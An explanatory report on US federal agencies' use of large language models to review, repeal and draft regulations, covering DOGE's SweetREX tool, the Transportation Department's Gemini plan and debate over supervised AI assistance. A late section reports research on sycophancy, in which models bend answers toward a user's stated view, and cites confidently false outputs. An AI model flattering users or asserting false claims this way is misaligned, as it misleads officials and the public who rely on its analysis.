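# Government use of AI in writing and reviewing regulations: who decides, who checks, and what rules have been proposed

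## How a regulation is made and where AI is now used

Rulemaking is the procedure by which a government agency makes, changes or repeals a binding regulation under authority from a statute. In the United States, Congress sets an aim and some limits in a statute, and specialist agencies in the executive branch develop most of the detail, as Dudley explains in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Agencies have begun to use, or plan to use, large language models (LLMs) to sort public comments, judge which existing regulations the law requires, and draft new ones. LLMs, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that produce text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Statutes give officials the power to make rulemaking decisions, so the dispute is over whether officials still decide when software supplies the options, the text and the reasons.

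It is hard to establish how often agencies do this. They must by law publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, but these cover every kind of government work. The administrative-law scholar Bridget Dooling writes in the abstract of a forthcoming article that agencies use AI to write regulations and do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from inventory entries, leaked documents and interviews with staff.

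### From the statute to a draft

A 2013 rule on mortgage lending shows how a regulation is usually made. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued the rule, which bans companies from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate or other terms of the loans. Mike Silver, who helped write the rule and is now a lawyer in private practice, describes the work in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*.

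The CFPB's power to write the rule came from Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, had amended the older Truth in Lending Act, and the CFPB's rule turned some of those amendments into working requirements. An agency needs authority from a statute to issue binding rules. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that an agency with such authority "stands in the place of Congress and makes law." The more precisely Congress writes the statute, the less room the agency has to set its own policy.

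The political appointees who run an agency usually choose which regulations it will work on, sometimes because a statute requires a rule by a certain date. A member of the public can also petition for a rule, and an agency that is still unsure may publish an advance notice asking for information, as the Federal Register explains in *The Rulemaking Process* (2013).

AI has entered rulemaking mainly through retrospective review, in which agencies re-examine regulations already in force. In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended ways to use algorithmic tools to find rules that are outdated or redundant, or that contain typing errors and wrong cross-references. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), Elizabeth Skerry's memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes these recommendations. The Department of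 Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, had a broader aim. Its associates at the housing department, HUD, built a tool to find sections of regulations that no statute requires. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, argues that software suits this kind of search because there is too much federal regulation for staff to read through, and the tool can show them where to look.

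Whether a statute requires a given section is often a matter of legal judgment, unlike a broken cross-reference, which is a matter of fact. The CFPB is now considering repeal of the loan officer pay provision. Silver points out that if it is repealed, the underlying statute, which is far more onerous than the rule, takes effect automatically. A search for text that the law does not require could flag the provision as dispensable without identifying this consequence, so a person would have to notice it.

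Once the agency has a subject, its career staff do the analysis. Subject experts gather the evidence, economists estimate costs and benefits, and lawyers work out what the statute permits. For the loan officer rule, seven attorneys and economists worked nearly full-time for more than a year. Agencies must also consider the effect on small businesses, and in some cases the CFPB must convene a panel of small-business representatives before it proposes a rule, then publish a report on what they said. Much of the judgment at this step is about what things are worth. For example, an economist weighing clean air against compliance costs must decide how to treat a benefit that has no market price.

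Far more uses of AI have been proposed at this stage than documented. Skerry, who opposes the idea, reports its proponents' claim that software could compare more variables and assumptions in an impact analysis than people can. Some of the academics who spoke to ProPublica in January 2026 thought an LLM could save time as a closely supervised research assistant, which would presumably include searching the literature. Silver more modestly suggests letting AI produce most of the small-business report, because it follows a template and contains little analysis.

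The agency then drafts a rulemaking document, which has two parts. The regulatory text binds people and goes into the Code of Federal Regulations; it may be a paragraph long. The preamble sets out the agency's legal basis, evidence and reasons. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, as Jordan Ascher notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). The preamble generally accounts for most of that length. Lawyers usually write the draft, but it passes back and forth between the team, other offices and the agency's leadership, who often work out policy in those exchanges. An LLM can produce both parts in minutes. The Department of Transportation (DOT) plans to use Gemini to do this, and one staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

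### Review, comment and signature

Before most agencies can publish a significant proposal, they must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. Under a 1993 executive order, still in force with amendments, OIRA checks the draft against the president's policy, examines the cost-benefit analysis and collects other agencies' views. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a ten-step outline by the federal firearms bureau (ATF), shows that OIRA reviews the rule before the proposal is published and again before the final version is. The loan officer rule skipped this stage because the order did not then subject independent regulators such as the CFPB to OIRA review. Skerry reports that proponents of AI have suggested an LLM could draft the agency's replies to other agencies' comments.

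The next stage is notice and comment, the core of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the default rulemaking procedure. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking that gives its legal authority and the terms or subject of the rule. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days, and the agency must answer the significant comments before it issues the final rule. The CFPB's 2017 payday lending rule, which Silver also worked on, drew more than 1.4 million comments, and processing them took what he calls "an army of contractors."

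Agencies have used software to sort comments for longer than they have used it for any other part of rulemaking. Before that, contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The consulting firm ICF advertises a program called CommentWorks, which groups excerpts from comments by issue. ICF's *U.S. federal agency rulemaking support* claims that dozens of agencies have relied on the program for more than a decade. This is the vendor's own claim, but it is consistent with Coglianese's account.

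These older tools only sort texts into categories or score them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses them alongside newer ones. Its analysts spent a great deal of time reading comments by hand, so a team added topic modelling, which groups comments on similar matters, and sentiment analysis, which scores how favourable the wording is. The inventory entry, HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, also covers a generative model. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that this model classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about the proposal. Lee also reports that DOT uses agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

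An LLM that only labels comments is being used as a narrow tool, but with a different prompt the same model can summarise the objections, draft a reply to each and explain why the agency has rejected them. A topic model can put a comment in the wrong pile, and the commenter may then get no answer, but it cannot invent a reason for the agency's decision. The APA requires agencies to give the public their reasons, which is why LLMs have caused an argument that twenty years of sorting software did not. CDO Magazine reports that DOT's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, has spoken of using AI both to digest and understand tens of thousands of comments and to respond to them.

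After the comment period, the staff revise the rule or leave it unchanged, and write the final preamble with the agency's responses to comments. OIRA reviews the rule again if it is significant. An official with authority under the statute, such as a cabinet secretary or the CFPB's director, approves the final rule, and the agency publishes it, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court may set the rule aside because it exceeds the statute, violates a constitutional right, or was issued without a required procedure. It may also find the rule "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the rule is unreasonable or not reasonably explained. Judges look for that explanation mainly in the preamble.

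A repeal goes through the same stages as a new rule, according to *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from EELP, Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. But an agency may go straight to a final rule if it has good cause to find that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." The Trump administration has told agencies to use this exception to repeal regulations that it regards as unlawful on their face. Silver criticises this step because deciding what is unlawful takes the kind of judgment that public comment exists to test.

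An agency can use a direct final rule for changes that it expects nobody to oppose. It publishes the rule as final, without proposing it first, and gives a date when it will take effect unless someone files a significant adverse comment within a set period. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and has to start again with an ordinary proposal. Agencies usually justify the procedure by saying that full notice and comment is unnecessary. It suits corrections and minor updates, but it gives outsiders less opportunity to catch a mistake, whether a person or an AI system made it.

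### Power, labour and influence

Arguments about AI in rulemaking often confuse three separate questions: who has the legal power to issue a rule, who does the work of producing it, and who in fact determines what it requires. For the loan officer rule, the CFPB's director had the legal power, and seven attorneys and economists did the work. Congress determined part of what the rule required when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the staff shaped more of it by choosing which options to put forward. It is hard to say exactly how much was left for the director to decide.

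Long before LLMs, people without the power to decide on a regulation did some of the work of making it. Dooling and the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter surveyed agencies' rulemaking contacts and interviewed 45 officials, contractors and experts. They found that contractors help with nearly every task in rulemaking, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*. Contractors research the evidence, prepare impact analyses and summarise comments, as ACUS notes in *Contractors in Rulemaking*. The contractor ICF also offers to draft regulatory documents, based on "decisions and direction from federal agency staff." Agencies may not legally contract out "inherently governmental functions", and ACUS reminds them that their own officials must properly oversee what contractors do. But agencies do not have to disclose which parts of a rule a contractor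 produced, as Brookings points out.

Influence over a rule is harder to see than the work of writing it. Potter's book *Bending the Rules*, which she discussed with the Niskanen Center, presents evidence that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and keep the procedure short to reduce scrutiny from lobbyists and the other branches of government. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes agencies as essentially finalising a rule before they take comments, then using the final document to protect it against lawsuits. If that is right, the people who frame the early options may have more influence over a rule than the official who signs it.

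An LLM has no legal power, but it does some of the work of making regulations. Its influence depends on where in the process an agency uses it and how much people revise its output. Using a model to sort comments into topics may change very little, but using one to choose which regulations an official considers for repeal narrows the decision, even if the official reads everything the model selects. The person who writes the prompt also gains influence, because an LLM's output reflects how the question is framed. Silver thinks this could produce rules built on false premises.

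There are three positions on how agencies should use AI in rulemaking. Leaders at DOT, like DOGE before them, want AI to do most of the drafting and staff to edit and correct it, because they think the current process is far too slow. Ascher and Silver want agencies to use LLMs as assistants, with staff examining the reasoning themselves and officials continuing to make the policy. Public Citizen wants to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether, and proposes safeguards only because agencies are already using it.

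## The case for letting AI do most of the drafting

People who want AI to do most of the drafting usually argue first that rulemaking takes too long. Even Silver, who rejects their remedy, writes that a rule can take a decade or more to develop, write and bring into force. A presidential term lasts four years. James Burnham, DOGE's general counsel for six months in 2025, told The Washington Post by text message that AI was "one logical strategy to make significant progress in that finite amount of time." The Post quoted him that July in a report by Hannah Natanson and colleagues, which the blogger JL (2025) reposted in *DOGE Builds AI Tool*. On this view, the delay is undemocratic as well as wasteful, because voters who have replaced a president are still bound by the previous president's regulations until agency staff finish repealing them.

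Burnham's *State Farm and Making Deregulation Make Sense* gives the legal side of the argument. In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Burnham believes that many existing rules go further than their statutes allow, and he wanted to use the decision to repeal as many as possible. The obstacle is *State Farm* (1983), in which the Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on automatic seatbelts because the administration had not explained the repeal well enough. Courts have examined repeals closely ever since, and they can reject one over a single gap in the reasoning.

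Burnham wants the Court to narrow *State Farm* or overrule it, because a repeal frees people whereas a new rule burdens them. Until then, he writes, the administration needs people to write repeals that will survive in court, though probably fewer than ever because of AI. He adds that human lawyers and policy experts must still do "substantial work" after agencies have used every AI tool they have. According to a reply on Notice & Comment, an agency whose new factual findings contradict its old ones must give a more detailed justification and address the evidence it cited for the original rule. If so, repeals of heavily researched rules will need the most human work.

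Some evidence that staff time is the bottleneck comes from inside the administration. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one. By July they were well behind the pace of his first term, according to the head of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that tracks regulation. Nearly all their savings came from repealing one rule on what businesses must report about their owners. One person involved told the Post that agencies lacked the staff and time to write the repeal notices, and called this "a big reason for the holdup." DOGE's cuts to the workforce had contributed to the shortage.

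Burnham also describes how several agencies sped up drafting by putting their lawyers and policy experts in one place. These task forces drafted dozens of repeals in days or weeks, much faster than by sending each draft up through the usual layers of review. This complicates the case for AI a little, because it suggests that a good part of the delay comes from passing drafts around an agency, and an LLM that writes faster does not shorten that delay.

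Supporters can also point out that people make drafting errors. In 2020 the health department used an AI tool to find archaic wording, defunct provisions and outdated terms in its regulations, all of which staff had written or left in place. An AI draft with mistakes may therefore be no worse than the human draft it replaces. But the clean-up shows only that old rules contain errors that software can find, and it doesn't show how often software makes errors when it writes rules.

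None of these supporters proposes letting software issue rules by itself. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that AI, with human oversight, lets power "flow away from bureaucracy and back to elected officials." Its example is Virginia, which cut its regulatory requirements by 26.8% in four years and claims $1.2 billion in annual savings. But the piece describes the state's use of AI as building on that record, so most of the cuts presumably came from older methods. In *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Bridget Dooling and Jordan Ascher name Reeve Bull the most optimistic contributor to a series of posts on AI and the APA. Bull thinks LLMs can draft complex legal analyses that draw on several texts at once. His abstract, on Notice & Comment's *Symposia* page, urges federal agencies to learn from Virginia.

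John Nay, founder of the compliance-software company Norm Ai, and Troy Paredes, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, make a milder case in a law review article, *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), and an op-ed, *When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (2025). They want regulators to use AI to analyse how a proposed rule would work in many scenarios, so that the rules they adopt are likely to do more good than harm. People would still make the final judgment. This supports AI drafting only indirectly, since an agency could accept the whole proposal and still have its lawyers do all the drafting.

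### SweetREX at the housing department

In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, DOGE estimated that about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. By its count, statutes require 38% of regulations, and agencies need another 12% that no statute requires. DOGE planned to delete the remaining half. Agencies had until 1 September to list their deletions, and DOGE wanted to finish by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

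A regulation that no statute requires may still be lawful, because Congress often permits an agency to make a rule without ordering it to. DOGE's test therefore goes well beyond removing unlawful rules. Whether to keep a permitted rule is a policy choice that a closer reading of the statute will not settle.

At HUD the tool was called SweetREX, after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The advocacy group Democracy Forward used freedom-of-information requests to obtain slides about the tool and a guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, which describe each step from the first search to the final rule.

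The model starts with a section of a regulation and the statutes that the agency cites as authority for it, which the program fetches from the official online edition of the US Code. DOGE directs the comparison with more than 8,000 words of prompts. The listed inputs don't include court decisions or preambles. The model therefore compares the wording of the rule and the statutes without the agency's original reasons for the rule. Under *State Farm*, an agency has to address those reasons when it repeals the rule.

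Staff receive the results in a spreadsheet with one row for each section. The tool enters YES or NO under the heading "Statutorily Required" and adds an explanation. The reviewer chooses AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE removes a section from the exercise, for example because another rulemaking already covers it. If a section stays, the reviewer then considers deleting parts of it. In the guide's example, which comes from farm regulation, the candidates for partial deletion include civil penalties for sugar processors who sell more than their allocation.

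DOGE derived nine criteria for the analysis from *Loper Bright* and one of Trump's executive orders. Four concern legal authority: whether the section rests on the best reading of the statute, raises serious constitutional concerns, depends on power that Congress could not lawfully delegate, or settles a major question without clear authorisation. A fifth covers classification by race. A sixth is whether the section only repeats the statute, which software can plausibly check by comparing the two texts.

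The other three criteria call for policy judgments, as DOGE itself says: whether the costs to private parties outweigh the public benefits, whether the section holds back innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdens small businesses. Nothing on DOGE's list of inputs would let the model estimate costs or benefits. Even the legal criteria are hard to apply. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* is too recent, and too vague about how Congress can delegate authority, for an LLM to feasibly reach reasoned judgments from it.

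Under the guide, reviewers must do more work to keep a section than to delete it. DOGE told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." A reviewer who accepts a deletion selects AGREE and has almost nothing more to do on that row. A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the tool has marked for deletion must write about three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it is essential to the agency's mission, its statutory duties or the integrity of a programme. Deleting a section that the tool would keep takes only about one sentence.

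Writing a few sentences about one section is easy, but DOGE claimed decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks, more than 100 every working day. At that pace, a tired reviewer has a strong reason to agree with the AI, even without automation bias, the general tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. DOGE's supporters answer that ordinary procedure already favours keeping rules, because repealing a rule takes work and leaving it alone takes none, and that an elected government may decide to favour repeal instead. That justifies having a default, but it does not explain why the reasons for deleting a rule should be shorter than the reasons for keeping it, when a court will ask the agency to explain only the deletion.

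For each section, policy staff also recommend an ordinary proposal if the deletion may be controversial or a direct final rule if they expect no serious objection. In urgent cases they can recommend an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication, before the agency collects comments. A lawyer then uploads the spreadsheet and receives a marked-up regulation, a proposal and a direct final rule, with preambles, and edits these documents before they go to OIRA.

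The reasons in these drafts come from the spreadsheet. If a reviewer has disagreed with the tool, the model works the reviewer's explanation into the draft. Reviewers may also correct the tool's reasoning, but they do not have to, and when they only select AGREE, the row contains only the tool's reasons. A team could therefore approve every deletion, as DOGE promised it would, without writing any of the agency's justification.

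DOGE planned to automate the comment stage as well. In a few minutes, the software would group hundreds of thousands of comments by the argument they make. Lawyers would adjust the groups and select the arguments they wanted in the final rule, and the tool would email them a complete draft of the rule within minutes. That selection is important because the agency must answer every significant comment. A critic warned Government Executive (2026) that officials could just as easily tell such a tool to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. Much of the process did not yet exist when DOGE presented it. The slides promised the comment tool for August and the final-rule tool for September, with anything beyond a basic economic analysis to follow "in a month or so."

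### The hours DOGE claimed

DOGE's figures for the time saved have caused some confusion. The page released from HUD gives average hours per regulatory section and covers only the lawyers' time.

| Task | Lawyers' hours now | Lawyers' hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Research what the statute requires and select what to keep | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and respond to 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
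| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

A fall from 30 hours to 1.2 is a saving of 96%, but the same slide gives the saving as 93%. Silver, who read the copy that the Post published, reports that there are also six hours for policy analysts, which makes 36 hours in all, and that the tool would reduce this total to 2.4. Those totals give both the 93% saving and the fifteenfold increase in output in the slide's title. The presentation's figure of 3.6 million hours for repealing 100,000 regulations, whose source the Post could not identify, is 36 hours multiplied by 100,000.

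The table does not support FedScoop's reading that the fall from 36 hours to 2.4 applies to comment review alone. DOGE allowed lawyers ten hours to review comments without the tool and 12 minutes with it. These are averages per section, so a rule that repeals fifty sections would get fifty times as long. Even then, the ten-hour baseline looks low, because the former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that comment review often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted out quickly.

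Silver thinks the 36-hour baseline is the least believable number in the presentation. His team put years of combined work into the loan officer rule, and though he accepts that a much leaner team could write the repeal, he calls the figure "highly dubious." The staff would have to explain why the agency had changed its mind and deal with the stricter statute that would take the rule's place. His criticism weakens DOGE's promise of 2.4 hours but not the argument about the bottleneck. If a repeal takes hundreds or thousands of hours, agencies have more to gain from any tool that shortens the work, though they also have more chances to make mistakes.

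### What became of SweetREX

Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that staff there had recently used an AI tool to review hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000, and suggest edits or deletions. One of them said that it had sometimes misread the law. DOGE also claimed that the tool had written all of the CFPB's repeals, which the Post could not confirm. DOGE was still developing SweetREX when Wired described it in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

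Officials responded cautiously. A White House spokesperson told reporters that the administration was exploring "all options", as E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* also reports, but had approved no single plan. HUD's spokesperson said the department had not finalized any decisions on using AI to cut regulations, and that the aim was to add to staff judgment rather than replace it. HUD did not reply when FedScoop later asked whether it had deployed the tool.

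It is still unclear whether SweetREX led to any repeals. A person familiar with the released papers told FedScoop that neither the papers nor the Federal Register would settle the question, and HUD's AI inventory does not list the tool. DOGE has disbanded. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida concedes that the announcement may look like a marketing ploy but thinks the proposal is worth taking seriously.

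The deregulation drive continued without DOGE. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) criticises the administration's plan to make more use of the good-cause exception, which lets agencies skip public comment. Skipping comment can save more time than faster drafting, and it doesn't require AI. But the article warns that repeals made this way are less likely to survive in court, especially if businesses had invested in reliance on the old rule.

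### The Transportation Department's plan

DOT wants AI to write new regulations as well as repeals. In December 2025 it demonstrated its version of Gemini to more than 100 employees, including division heads and senior lawyers. ProPublica reported that one of them recalled the presenter saying Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing the rest. The following month Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

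On a generous reading, staff would have nearly a month to check and improve a draft that took 20 minutes to produce. But one employee left the demonstration with the impression that staff would "proofread this machine product." The 30 days also cover only the first part of the process. OIRA's review, the comment period and the revision come afterwards, and they would take as long as before unless DOT automated its share of them too.

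According to the meeting notes, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. This argument has some merit, because a rule that arrives years late also does harm, and an agency can amend a mediocre one. But DOT regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, and in the remarks ProPublica quotes, Zerzan did not distinguish rules on these from routine ones. Mike Horton, who was DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

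The demonstration did not help the department's case. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords from it into Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, which is the only legally binding part. Another recalled the presenter describing most of what goes into DOT's preambles as "word salad", although judges look there for the agency's reasons. Still, this was a single live trial using a few keywords. A lawyer who gave the model the statute, the evidence and a clear policy decision would surely get a better draft.

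The 80% to 90% figure is the presenter's claim as an attendee remembered it, and ProPublica reports no measurement behind it. In *AI-Generated Regulations*, Raso (2025) had generative AI draft a rule and found the result relatively cursory, without the depth of explanation that people expect from an agency. It did better at summarising comments. Raso expected later models to improve, and they have improved a great deal since January 2025, so his test is weak evidence of what Gemini can draft now. It still suggests that the explanation, which the presenter dismissed as filler, is the harder part to automate.

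ProPublica could identify only one product of the DOT plan, the aviation rule mentioned earlier, which the department had not yet published. If DOT has published an AI-drafted rule since, readers might not know, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. The uses that Lee found elsewhere in the government in 2026 mostly involve handling public comments.

DOT did not answer ProPublica's questions, and it is not clear that its plan is part of a wider policy. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies. One of them thought DOT's claim was "very much a marketing thing."

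### Capacity and incentives

DOGE and DOT mainly promise speed. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, hopes for broader improvements. He describes bureaucracy as how a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale. In his view, AI could improve all of these and also make agencies "scrutable", so that outsiders can see how they reached a decision. He expects bureaucracy to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and perhaps to grow alongside it.

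The economist James Broughel, who has spent his career studying regulation, agrees that government is slow and expensive but rejects Caputo's conclusion in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). He thinks Caputo describes what agencies can produce but leaves out what officials want. An agency's published reasoning shows how it reached a decision only if the agency used that reasoning, and Broughel thinks officials mostly make decisions outside the public process, which they treat as a formality. If their incentives stay the same, he argues, AI will give them better-looking justifications for decisions they have already made.

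Broughel also expects AI to worsen the information that agencies receive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 52 programme offices, and almost all of them reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change to rules. Detailed comments were valuable partly because someone who had paid for a lawyer's time probably had something at stake and knew something about the subject. AI lets anybody produce an expert-sounding comment for little money, and people abused the system even before that. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of the net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic, were fake.

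He compares the result to the used-car market in a well-known paper by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay full price for a sound one, so the owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, an agency that cannot tell an informed comment from an imitation may give less weight to all of them, and informed people will stop writing. The agency would then publish more polished documents based on worse information.

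In a note introducing Broughel's article, Caputo answers that AGI could supply the missing incentives. Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly, and an agency that expects this scrutiny has a reason to be honest about how it decided. He concedes that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways, that greater capability might not bring more accountability, and that changes to the law are probably necessary.

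SweetREX is a fair test of both positions. Its spreadsheet records, for every section, what the tool recommended, why, which employee reviewed the recommendation and whether that person disagreed. If HUD published the spreadsheet beside a proposed repeal, a court or a member of the public with an AI system could count how often staff overruled the tool and read their reasons. Few agencies have ever given such a detailed account of how they chose which rules to cut. But HUD left the tool out of its AI inventory, and outsiders needed a freedom-of-information request to learn that deletion was the default. Caputo may be right about what the technology makes possible, but at HUD, at least, Broughel was right about officials' incentives.

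## The case for AI as a supervised assistant

DOGE and DOT both said people would stay involved, but left them little to do except correct a finished draft. The middle view keeps the LLM but gives staff the larger job. Jordan Ascher's April 2026 essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, sets out this view most fully. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes that agencies manage an LLM roughly as they manage a junior employee. A law clerk or research assistant can do sophisticated work, but a competent manager reads it before relying on it, and reads it more closely when a mistake would be serious.

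Much of the appeal of a supervised AI assistant is that agencies already know how to manage one, since senior officials have always delegated work to people who make mistakes. Mike Horton complained that DOT's plan was like putting a high school intern in charge of the rules. Ascher's assistant would be better read than an intern and would not be in charge. It would review the literature, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal, improve the prose and perhaps summarise comments.

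Unlike a junior lawyer, an LLM has no career to lose and lacks an employee's grasp of context. Ascher acknowledges these differences and concludes that an LLM's work needs even closer review than a person's. A supervisor can keep up with a junior lawyer who writes a few pages a day, but an LLM can produce more in an afternoon than a whole division can read in a week. Ascher therefore wants agencies to limit their use of LLMs to what their staff can properly review.

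### Fluency and training data

An LLM generates words that are statistically likely given its training data, so its prose tends to sound plausible and confident whether or not it is accurate. In a human draft, clumsy or hesitant writing is often a sign that the author didn't understand the subject well. An LLM's draft contains few such signs, so reviewers have to check the claims directly, including every citation.

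Cary Coglianese gives an example of AI error from New Year's Day 2026 in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, which The Regulatory Review republished as *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. Before the Rose Bowl had started, Google's Gemini told people searching for football results that Indiana had beaten Alabama. It also named Georgia as the winner of the Sugar Bowl, which Georgia went on to lose. The anecdote is nine months old and covers two games, so it shows the kind of error to expect but not how often current models make it.

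An LLM's output also depends partly on chance, so the same question can get different answers. Ascher recommends asking more than once, or with slightly different instructions, because disagreement between the answers reveals uncertainty that a single answer would hide. He adds that agreement should increase confidence, but agreement helps rule out only some kinds of error. If a model misreads a statute at random one time in five, three independent runs will all misread it less than 1% of the time. But if the model misreads the statute because most published commentary contains the same mistake, all three runs will probably agree and be wrong.

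Because LLMs depend on their training data, they are good at explaining legal and technical ideas that many people have written about, but much less reliable on the particular facts of a rulemaking unless staff supply the documents. SweetREX's listed inputs left out preambles and court decisions, so on this view it lacked documents that any supervisor would have given a new lawyer. A model's account of a hazard may also favor regulated companies if they wrote most of the literature on it.

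Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, prefer a model trained on the agency's own data to a public one such as ChatGPT, because the agency can then examine the training data. Agencies usually customise a general-purpose model, so they can examine only the data they added.

### Asking without leading

LLMs mostly do what users ask. A user who wants support for a conclusion will usually get it, including weak but presentable arguments. Over a long conversation, a premise the user mentioned in passing can become an assumption behind every later answer. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to match its answers to the user's apparent views.

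DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities shows how a leading prompt can skew a model's answers. In 2025 two DOGE staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. DOGE adopted all the answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants, as Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*. A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026, and the prompt helped to show the government's motive. A newer model might write better explanations, but almost anything relates "at all" to inclusion, so a model that followed the prompt would still answer yes for a great many grants.

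Ascher's remedy is for staff to ask the model for substantial objections before its conclusion. The order matters because an LLM bases each passage on what it has already written, so objections written after a firm conclusion tend not to overturn it. He also wants models to flag uncertain claims and set out competing schools of thought. Agencies would put these requests in the system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation), and staff would repeat them in individual prompts.

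Staff would also write prompts that don't signal the answer they prefer, and anyone reviewing an output would see the prompts that produced it. Reviewers need the prompts to tell analysis from advocacy, because a memo concluding that a statute permits a repeal looks much the same whether staff asked the AI if the statute permits it or asked for the best case that it does.

Research on 2026 models supports the advice about leading questions. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. In several model families, newer releases agreed less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Claude Sonnet 5.5's agreement fell by 39 percentage points. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average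 of 24 points across all models.

Unlike those questions, the 42,000 factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) had right answers. The paper tested 14 models whose developers publish the weights, none of them among the most advanced. All became less accurate when the user stated a wrong opinion, though larger models were less affected. The most damaging wording was "we think the answer is X", which cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the prompt went on to ask what "we" think, and a model could reasonably answer by repeating the user's view. Claims of expertise made little difference.

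Neither experiment involved regulations. Still, people in an agency write "we think" and "we've decided" to each other, so staff who write to an LLM as they would to a colleague will often lead it toward the agency's position without meaning to. Starting a new conversation with a question that doesn't reveal that position takes almost no effort.

It is less clear how much the standing instructions help. Ascher reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong, but he could not tell whether this was because of the instruction or the model's design. He also admits that careful prompting will not stop staff under pressure from steering a model, deliberately or not, towards the answer their superiors want.

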